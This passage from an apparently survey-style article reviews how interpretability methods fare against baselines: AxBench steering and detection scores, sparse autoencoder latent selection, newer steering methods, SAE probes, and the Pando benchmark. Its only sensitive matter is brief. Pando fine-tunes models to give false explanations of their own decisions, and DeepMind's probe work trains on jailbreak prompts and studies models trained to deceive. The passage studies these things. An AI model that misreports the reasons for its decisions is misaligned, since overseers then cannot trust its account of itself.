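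For each concept, the training set contains 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. GPT-4o-mini writes the texts with the concept by working it into responses to ordinary instructions. The detection test also includes hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense, such as a text about a river bank when the concept is banking. A method scores every token, and the text's score is its highest token score. AUROC measures how well these scores separate texts with the concept from texts without it.

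In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions for each concept while the method steers it toward that concept. The experimenter tries a range of strengths, chooses the best strength on five of the instructions, and scores the method on the other five.

### How one zero sinks a steering score

GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it addresses the instruction ($i$), and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

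$$\text{Overall} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, print some steered answers with their ratings. In one example, they amplified a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The answer received 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scores $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. In another, they amplified a latent for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing. The ratings, in the same order, were 2, 0 and 1, so the answer scores 0, although an ordinary average would give it 1.

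A method can therefore fail by steering too weakly, so that the concept doesn't appear, or too strongly, so that the model ignores the instruction or starts repeating itself. SAEs averaged 0.165, which could mean that about one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

### One direction for both tasks

Most of the methods find one direction $w$ in activation space and use it for both detection and steering. For detection, the score of a token with activation $h$ is the dot product $h \cdot w$. For steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations. The methods differ in how they find $w$.

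DiffMean is the difference-in-means direction from the Golden Gate Bridge example, and the linear probe uses the weights of its classifier. PCA takes the first principal component of the activations on the concept's examples, and LAT does the same with differences between pairs of activations. A supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained only to make responses that contain the concept more likely.

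Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which trains $w$ for both tasks at once. During training, it scores each token and then shifts every activation in the text by the average of the $k$ highest scores:

$$\Psi(h_j) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)$$

$$\Phi(h_j) = h_j + \left(\tfrac{1}{k}\,\|\mathrm{TopK}(\Psi(h))\|_1\right) w$$

The loss has two terms. The first falls as the shifted activations make the response that contains the concept more likely, which trains $w$ to steer. The second penalises scores outside the top $k$, which trains $w$ to respond to only a few tokens.

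Each concept comes from the label of an SAE latent. The SAE baseline detects the concept by how strongly that latent activates, and steers by adding the latent's decoder direction. A variant, SAE-A, ignores the latents' labels and picks the latent that best separates the training texts by AUROC. The prompting baseline detects a concept by asking a language model whether the text contains it, and steers by putting an instruction written by GPT-4o-mini before the user's request.

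### Results on the two tasks

The table gives averages over the four layers. Most of these figures also appear on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which includes a steering ranking.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
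| LoRA (finetuning through small added matrices) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SSV | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Input times gradient | 0.246 | – |

The bag-of-words classifier only counts words, without using the model's activations, yet it detects concepts about as well as SAE-A and almost as well as a linear probe. The hard negatives evidently don't make the test very hard, and the synthetic texts may be easier to classify than the natural datasets in other probing studies. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence of what the model represents.

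Steering scores vary much more. ReFT-r1 scores more than twice as high as DiffMean, but prompting still beats it by a wide margin, especially on the larger model, where prompting scores about 1.07 at both layers, compared with 0.63 and 0.40 for ReFT-r1. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since these models were trained to follow instructions. This objection matters for judging how well a method has located a concept, but not for someone who only wants the model to write about the concept.

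### Ranking nine methods twice

Nine methods have scores for both concept detection and steering. The correlation below was calculated from the published averages, and Wu and colleagues do not report it.

| Method | Detection rank | Steering rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Linear probe | 2 | 8 | 36 |
| ReFT-r1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompting | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| SAE-A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
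| SSV | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| LAT | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| SAE | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| PCA | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 80, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 80}{9 \times 80} \approx 0.33$$

The two rankings put 22 of the 36 pairs of methods in the same order and 14 in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.22. With only nine methods, a Spearman's rho below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance, so these figures are compatible with no relationship between the rankings. For single layers, rho is about 0.2 on Gemma-2-2B and roughly 0.5 on Gemma-2-9B.

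The result also depends heavily on the linear probe, which accounts for almost half of the total. Without it, rho rises from 0.33 to 0.67, so 0.33 can't be treated as a stable property of interpretability methods.

The scores are more informative than the ranks. Of the nine methods, the six best at detection score within 0.03 of one another on that task, but their steering scores range from 0.03 to 0.89. Among methods that detect well, the detection score is therefore almost no help in predicting the steering score. AxBench counts both tasks as utility, but most of the good detectors do little to change the model's output in the intended way.

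### Why a good detector can steer badly

Suppose, for example, that an activation has two numbers. The first is a concept signal (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not) plus ten times some unrelated quantity $n$, and the second is $n$ itself. A linear probe can recover the concept exactly by subtracting ten times the second number from the first. Its direction is therefore $(1, -10)$, where the second component serves only to cancel $n$.

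Steering along this direction changes the second number ten times as much as the first, so most of the change goes into $n$, which is unrelated to the concept. The text may become incoherent before the concept appears. DiffMean finds $(1, 0)$ instead, because $n$ has the same average with and without the concept. This fits the results, in which the two methods are almost equal at detection but DiffMean steers more than twice as well.

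DiffMean's direction can also fail to steer the model. If the model doesn't use the concept signal to choose its next words, adding more of the signal will do little.

A method can also steer well but detect concepts poorly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) tests a small trained add-on called a shift adapter on the 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B. The adapter steers better than AxBench's prompting baseline on that model, but its detection is only a little better than guessing. Raising its learning rate from 0.003 to 0.03 improved its steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 but lowered its detection AUROC from 0.607 to 0.571.

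The comparison between SAE and SAE-A shows the same problem within one dictionary. Choosing latents by AUROC raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the latents chosen by label were often not the best detectors. Steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent that responds to a concept in a text does not necessarily lead the model to write about that concept, which is what steering requires.

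### Latents that respond and latents that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025) gives each latent a separate score for each of these two roles. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most directly, found by projecting its decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are among those 20. A high score means the latent activates on the same tokens it promotes.

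For the output score, the experimenter strongly amplifies the latent while the model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,". Of the 20 tokens, take the one that the model now ranks highest. With $r$ as its rank, $p$ as its probability and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary,

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

If amplifying a latent makes the model almost certain to continue with one of the latent's own words, the score is close to 1. The calculation needs no examples of the concept.

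One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is nearly zero. Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it makes the model complete "She saw a" as a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

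Few latents score highly on both measures. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer and found high input scores mostly in early layers and high output scores in the last third. This helps explain SAE-A's result, because ranking latents by what activates them is unlikely to select those with high output scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in a feature that responds to business competition but promotes words about war.

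The first test of the output score is partly circular because it counts how often steered text contains the latent's 20 tokens, and the output score measures the probability of those same tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because a judge looks for the labelled concept. The table compares results on Gemma-2-9B.

| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
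| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the strictest filter, SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401) and come fairly close to LoRA at layer 20 (0.546 against 0.602). Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from better selection. But most of the gain at layer 31 appeared before filtering. The score rose by 0.247 when they reran the unfiltered test and by only 0.083 when they applied the filter. At layer 20, the filter accounted for most of the gain.

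The rerun used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, which AxBench had used. It also used new instructions because Wu and colleagues had not released theirs. Arad and colleagues mention the instructions and the instability of LLM judges as possible reasons for the higher scores.

Arad and colleagues also average in a different order from AxBench, which probably matters more than it seems. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer has ratings of 0, 2 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another has 2, 0 and 2. Both answers score 0 in AxBench, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of $3/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2$. This change can raise a method's score but never lower it,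 and it helps most when answers alternate between ignoring the concept and ignoring the instruction. Their comparison uses the published baseline scores, which don't have this benefit.

By contrast, prompting scores seem to reproduce well when the protocol stays close to the original. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 for prompting on Gemma-2-9B, compared with the published 1.075.

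Filtered SAEs are also hard to compare with other methods. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept from the average. The filtered score therefore covers only concepts for which the SAE has a latent with a strong output effect, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all 500. The filter predicts well which latents will steer, but it doesn't give the SAE a way to steer toward the dropped concepts.

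### New labels from forum tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that bad labels were also to blame. If a latent is mislabeled, the steered output may express exactly the concept the latent represents and still get a concept rating of 0. They therefore replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags people had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking, law and physics.

Their procedure treats each latent as a simple classifier. A latent predicts a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. The match between latent and tag is a weighted F1 score:

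$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct predictions, false alarms and misses. The weight $w$ depends on how common the tag is, which makes rare and common tags comparable. With their settings, $w$ is about 10 for a tag on 1 percent of posts, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. They discarded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

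On Gemma-2-9B, the latents chosen from several forums steered about as well as the published LoRA baseline, and much better than AxBench's SAEs. Prompting still did better. Prompting's score also rose with the new labels, which are simpler than many of Neuronpedia's and presumably easier to follow.

Jørgensen and Hansen use different concepts, layers (17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31) and SAEs from those in AxBench. Their SAEs are wider and very sparse, with about ten latents active per token. They test each latent with 20 instructions and 20 possible strengths. They present separate tuning for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also chose the strength separately for each concept, using less data.

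These changes are unlikely to explain the result, because the same researchers also tested 100 random latents with their original Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. In Arad and colleagues' rerun, by contrast, unfiltered SAEs had already improved. The latents that the new procedure selected did better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so selection and labelling each seem to have helped.

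The selected latents almost matched prompting on the concept rating, so the remaining gap must come mostly from answers that ignore the instruction or read badly. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this and describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model. They see more use for it in research, where it can confirm what a latent does.

Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so latents chosen for how well they detect a tag also steered well. This is harder to reconcile with the distinction between input and output latents. SAE-A chose latents in a similar way but scored only 0.157, probably because it needed a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could search all the tags in a forum and keep the 50 best matches. A latent that matches a common tag almost perfectly may be one of the few that both detect and produce a concept. Sparsity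 made little difference here, although Wang and colleagues' study of 90 SAEs had linked it to steering.

Whether this is a fair test of SAEs depends on what they are used for. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) objects that AxBench assumes a fixed set of concepts, while unsupervised methods generally find their own features. Testing an SAE on the features it finds suits someone who wants to know whether its latents are real causes of behaviour. But someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept can't switch to another one because the SAE handles it better.

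The judge may also make SAEs look worse than they are. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a latent tagged "cavalry" made the model explain an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by writing about a horse. The judge gave 0 for the concept, so the answer scored 0 overall, although the other two ratings were 1. However, the procedure did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs.

AxBench's LoRA baseline is also weak. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* retrained LoRA with a better learning rate and reported a score of 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.641 for AxBench's version at layer 20. No comparable figure exists for the 9B model, but SAEs that match the published LoRA score on that model may still be well behind a better-tuned LoRA.

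### Choosing latents by their neighbours

Two studies from August and September 2026 look for better ways to choose and use latents. Neither uses AxBench, so their numbers aren't directly comparable to the scores above.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that steer with many latents at once. These methods rank latents by statistics such as the difference in average strength between examples with and without the desired behaviour, and use the top $k$. To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of the resulting sets of 100 steered better than the top 100.

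They attribute this to feature splitting, which also seems to hurt wide SAEs on SAEBench. If several latents share one concept, some may rank low but still steer the model as intended. Their method adds latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, giving less weight to less similar latents. The gains were mostly small. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate rose from 59.7 to 62.7 percent for steering toward a different sentiment and from 80.8 to 85.3 percent for reducing toxic language. On Gemma-2-2B, with the same selection method, sentiment steering improved by 0.6 points and toxicity reduction hardly at all.

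On Llama-2-7B's sentiment task, the unmodified SAE version of difference-in-means succeeded 59.7 percent of the time, compared with 45.0 percent for difference-in-means on ordinary activations, though the SAE version produced somewhat less fluent text. On Gemma-2-2B, the two were much closer, and ordinary difference-in-means was slightly ahead on one of the three tasks. A set of latents can therefore work better than the single latent that AxBench allows for each concept.

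In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest amplification of a latent that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents whose decoder directions lie close to many others tended to need less amplification. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.546 on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and between −0.16 and −0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B.

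The proposed reason is that adding one direction also partly activates its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 10 along one moves the activation by 5 along the other. Neighbours that also promote refusal help, while those that represent something else would presumably cause side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not measure. The signal ranks latents but barely predicts the strength, and all the Gemma latents had already passed a filter like Arad and colleagues'. It could shorten the search for a good strength, but it hasn't yet improved a steering score.

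### Higher steering scores since 2025

Supervised methods have improved much more than SAEs have. RePS learns a single direction from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, instead train a single direction to reproduce how a steering prompt changes the activations. Their training target is the difference between the activations of the same response with and without the prompt.

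They found that prompting changes some tokens a lot and barely affects others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. Their A-PSR method therefore adjusts the strength for each token. With $h$ as the activation at one layer, $z$ as the steering direction, $v$ and $b$ as learned parameters, and $\alpha$ as the overall strength,

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot v + b)\,z$$

A-PSR does this at every layer, with a separate direction for each.

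Two other methods train a network that works for many concepts. HyperSteer reads a description of the concept and produces a steering vector. FLAS, from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, repeatedly moves the activation in small steps. If $\hat{c}$ is the description of the concept, $T$ the strength and $N$ the number of steps, usually three, each step is

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v_\theta\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, \hat{c}\right)$$

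The network $v_\theta$ can produce a different direction at every step and for every token. The table gives steering scores on the concepts for layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, one latent | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one direction | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| One direction trained to copy prompting | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
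| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

A single direction at one layer can therefore reach 0.90 on the larger model, almost three times DiffMean's score. The weak results in AxBench came at least partly from how the methods found their directions rather than from a limit on what a direction can do. SSV's last place may be especially weak evidence of such a limit. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a constant vector only to make the desired responses likely, and it scored 0.504 at a layer where SSV had scored close to zero.

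The experiments also bear on faithfulness, in the limited sense of matching what prompting does inside the model. Training a single direction to copy the activations that prompting produces steered Gemma-2-9B better than training it only on the resulting text, scoring about 0.90 against 0.63 to 0.67. On Gemma-2-2B, training on the text worked better, scoring 0.50 to 0.62 against 0.31 to 0.37 for copying activations.

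FLAS has the highest scores in the table. It also beats prompting on concepts it never saw in training, clearly on the 2B model (1.015 against 0.762) and narrowly on the 9B model (1.113 against 1.091), though it needed thousands of training concepts to do so. With a single step, its score on the 2B model falls to 0.837, which is still above prompting. Jin and colleagues take the curved paths that FLAS learns as evidence that fixed directions oversimplify activation space. But the FLAS network has 98 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model, and a good score doesn't show which part of the original model, if any, represents the concept.

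AxBench also counts only two kinds of side effect, irrelevance and lack of fluency. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues retested 23 methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests. No activation method included the concept more successfully than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. This held for both Gemma models and included A-PSR and FLAS. They averaged the side effects together, so someone who cares about only some of them could reach a different conclusion.

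Prompting also remains hard to beat when a concept has many values. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests concepts such as animals and countries. It samples points from a method's representation of "animals", steers the model with each one, and checks whether the resulting texts mention only animals and whether they cover many different ones. None of the ten methods compared on four models consistently did better than prompting. Multi-dimensional regions around a concept's average activation steered more reliably than single directions. Much of this advantage came from starting at that average, and less came from the choice of directions around it.

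## Probing and behaviour prediction measured against ordinary methods

AxBench ranks methods against one another, and prompting usually comes first at steering. A stricter test of utility measures how much an interpretability tool adds to what a person can already do with ordinary probes and prompts. In studies of this kind, SAEs have added little or nothing. The tools that did help were gradient-based scores, which only one of the studies tested.

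### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that nobody knows a language model's true features, so the best available evidence for SAEs would be success at a real task. They chose probing and used 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. SAEBench's newer sparse-probing test uses the same collection, known as sae-probes.

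An ordinary probe in this study takes the activation at the text's last token as input. An SAE probe works like SAEBench's $k$-sparse probe, but it uses only the latents at that token and sets $k$ to 16 or 128. The main results use Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to do better than ordinary probes when data is poor. If a single latent represents the concept, a few examples should be enough to find it, whereas an ordinary probe requires fitting thousands of weights.

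With many SAEs to try, one of them may beat the ordinary probe on a given test set by luck. The study avoids this with a procedure called the quiver of arrows. For each dataset, the experimenter picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data and records its AUROC on separate test data. In the first round, the experimenter chooses from five ordinary methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. In the second round, SAE probes are added to the choices, and the change in test AUROC is their contribution, which can be negative. For example, if the best ordinary method scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the experimenter switches to the SAE probe and the test score falls by 0.02.

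| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Methods with and without SAE probes | SAE probe picked on 14 of 113 datasets; average test score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Methods with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Methods with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
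| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any level |
| Distribution shift | Altered test texts for 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

The last two rows use a direct comparison because validation data with wrong labels, or from the wrong distribution, predicts test performance poorly. In the harder conditions, validation selected SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, often enough that they could have improved the results.

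One of the shifted tasks shows how an SAE probe can fail. A latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the prompts, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Removing latents whose descriptions looked unrelated to the task recovered 0.024 and 0.052 AUROC on two datasets, much less than was lost to the shift.

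Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs that SAEBench's developers had trained on Gemma-2-2B. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### A stronger baseline

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes at detecting misuse of biology. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt instead of its activation at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this approach on 60 datasets. Their SAE probes beat the ordinary methods 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent when the probes read only the last token.

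But this comparison lets the SAE probe read the whole text and the ordinary probe only its last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built an ordinary probe that also reads every token. With $x_t$ as the activation at token $t$, and $q$ and $v$ as learned vectors,

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ scores each token for the concept. Adding this probe to the ordinary methods reduced the SAE win rate from 19.6 to 8.7 percent. That is a difference of only six or seven of the 60 datasets, but it is more than half of the SAEs' apparent advantage.

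Weak baselines may also have made other results look stronger than they were. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to a study by Gallifant and colleagues that reported positive results for SAE classifiers when compared with baselines that used only the last token. They add that attributing the whole disagreement between the two studies to the baseline would require both to use the same data, feature selection and classifiers.

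Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find faults in datasets, and ordinary probes pointed to the same faults. In a set of human and AI texts, the most useful latent responded mainly to punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation. A second latent drew attention to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical, and logistic regression could find them too. The SAE was not entirely redundant, though, because the single latent classified those mislabelled sentences better than logistic regression did.

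### Harmful intent and Google DeepMind's decision

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in a 2025 blog post. They argued that if SAEs are ever going to help with problems such as detecting deception, they should already make some practical task easier. The team chose one task with obvious practical value, detecting prompts with harmful intent, including those that contain jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals).

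The training data combined harmful requests, ordinary instructions and four jailbreaks. The final test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the final test. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

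Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the final test, which used unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. The probing results alone would not have been enough for this decision. Smith and colleagues also cite the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench's steering scores, a study of unlearning, and known faults such as feature absorption. They think the field has probably over-invested in SAEs, but they don't consider SAEs useless. In this project, an SAE latent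 for question marks showed the team that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected the data, which presumably made the linear probe generalise better too, so the SAE contributed to the baseline's success.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected in the comments that the experiment does not test how well SAEs decompose activations. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because a rule based on a few clear concepts isn't necessarily the best classifier. He also does not count a linear probe used only to classify as an interpretability tool. He thinks the probe's success shows that this task doesn't need interpretability, which counts against the whole field more than against SAEs.

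A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE did not learn it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the model has no such concept, an SAE without a latent for it is accurate, and its low utility isn't evidence of low faithfulness.

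### Known concepts and unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend SAEs on different grounds. They separate tasks that start with a known concept from tasks whose answer is a concept. Someone must name a concept before detecting it, steering toward it or removing it from a model, and labelled examples or a prompt then work well. But a researcher might ask what makes people click on news headlines. The answer could be surprise, a familiar concept that the researcher had no reason to single out. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts without needing labels, and the researcher can check which ones predict clicks, whereas an ordinary probe must be trained on a concept chosen in advance.

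This distinction fits the published results fairly well. The negative results from AxBench and from Kantamneni and colleagues concern known concepts. The positive results that Peng and colleagues cite include hypotheses about headlines and congressional speeches, and studies of the concepts a model represents while it does addition or writes a poem. They also acknowledge some successes with known concepts, such as Arad and colleagues' improved selection of latents for steering.

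The argument gives weaker support to the claim that SAEs are the best tool for discovery, because that claim also requires comparison with baselines. Ordinary probes exposed the same punctuation flaw that the SAE did. In reply to Marks, one of the DeepMind authors wrote that it was still unclear whether SAEs generate hypotheses better than methods that don't use the model's internals.

Marks attributes only about a third of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems. He sees more value in cases where the concept is known but no labelled data isolates it. His example is using SHIFT, the method that SAEBench's SCR score automates, to remove gender from a profession classifier. But he accepts that deleting gendered words also does well on that task, so the result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed.

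### Hidden rules with a known answer

A labelled dataset gives the right answer about a text but not the reason a model behaves as it does, so Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained the reasons into the model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films and spotting policy violations. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's price and colour, and a hidden decision tree uses one to four of them. For example, a two-field rule might accept new cars below one price and used cars below another.

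The copies also differ in how they explain their decisions. One group learned to give the true rule, a second learned only the decisions, and a third learned to give a false rule based on entirely different fields. This matters because a tool can seem useful when asking the model would have worked just as well, a problem Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder.

They also derive a bound on how much a tool can help. Imagine the best possible predictor, which already has the example decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. Let $G$ be the accuracy it gains from the tool's output, and let $I$ be the information that this output adds about the model's decision. Then

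$$0 \le G \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

If $I$ is zero, the tool can't help. If $I$ were 0.02 nats (the natural unit of information), the gain in accuracy could be at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or ten percentage points. Because a real predictor falls short of the best possible one, extra information can also lower its accuracy.

In the experiment, GPT-5.1 is given ten inputs with the model's decisions and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other inputs. Without further help, the rule predicts 75.0 percent of decisions when the model gives no explanation, 73.0 percent when its explanations are true and 75.0 percent when they are false. The table gives the change in percentage points when GPT-5.1 is also given either a tool's output for the same ten inputs or the model's own explanation.

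| Added information | No explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching (RelP) | +4.7 | +6.4 | +3.7 |
| Plain gradient | +2.9 | +2.8 | +2.6 |
| SAE latents with descriptions | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Logit lens | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Similarity to input tokens | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Circuit tracing | −1.7 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| The model's own explanation | +1.4 | +8.8 | −1.9 |

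Only the two gradient methods helped in all three settings. The plain gradient measures how much small changes in each field's tokens affect the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits, and RelP modifies the backward pass to get better relevance scores. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking the model worked better than using any tool. The accuracies behind the table have 90 percent confidence intervals of about plus or minus two points, so RelP's gains are much more certain than the plain gradient's.

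Even these gains look smaller beside another baseline, which uses no interpretability tool or language model. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that samples decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. The program assumes that the rule is a tree. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent in the three settings, compared with 79.7, 79.4 and 78.7 percent for RelP. When explanations were false, knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as the best tool.

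### Why most of the tools did not help

Because the true rule is known, Zhong and colleagues could also check what each tool measures. For the car models, they calculated how much of the variation in a tool's scores depends on which field is being scored, and how much more depends on whether the rule uses that field. Use in the rule explained a further 56 percent of the variation for RelP and 19 percent for the plain gradient. It explained a further 2 percent for the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations directly into predicted words, while the field's identity explained 47 percent. The logit lens can therefore show that the model represents a car's colour, but it shows almost nothing about whether colour affects the decision. Scores from SAE latents identified the deciding fields no better than chance.

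A tool can find the right causes and still be of limited use for predicting decisions. Without explanations from the model, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 (16.8 points), but improved decision prediction by only 4.7 points. The difference was greatest for four-field rules, where field F1 rose by 22.7 points and accuracy by less than four. Predicting a decision also requires knowing the thresholds, which are hard to infer from ten examples.

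Zhong and colleagues then gave a coding agent about 25 hours to build a better predictor. The agent ran 78 experiments, some with SAE features, but beat RelP by only one or two points. This makes it less likely that the SAEs failed because of poor prompts. But the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained before the fine-tuning, so they may have no latent for a rule the model learned later.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

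*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tests interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. Adam Karvonen also led SAEBench. The study's pipeline, CHIVE, runs a model on real user conversations, looks for unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompts to find out what causes it.

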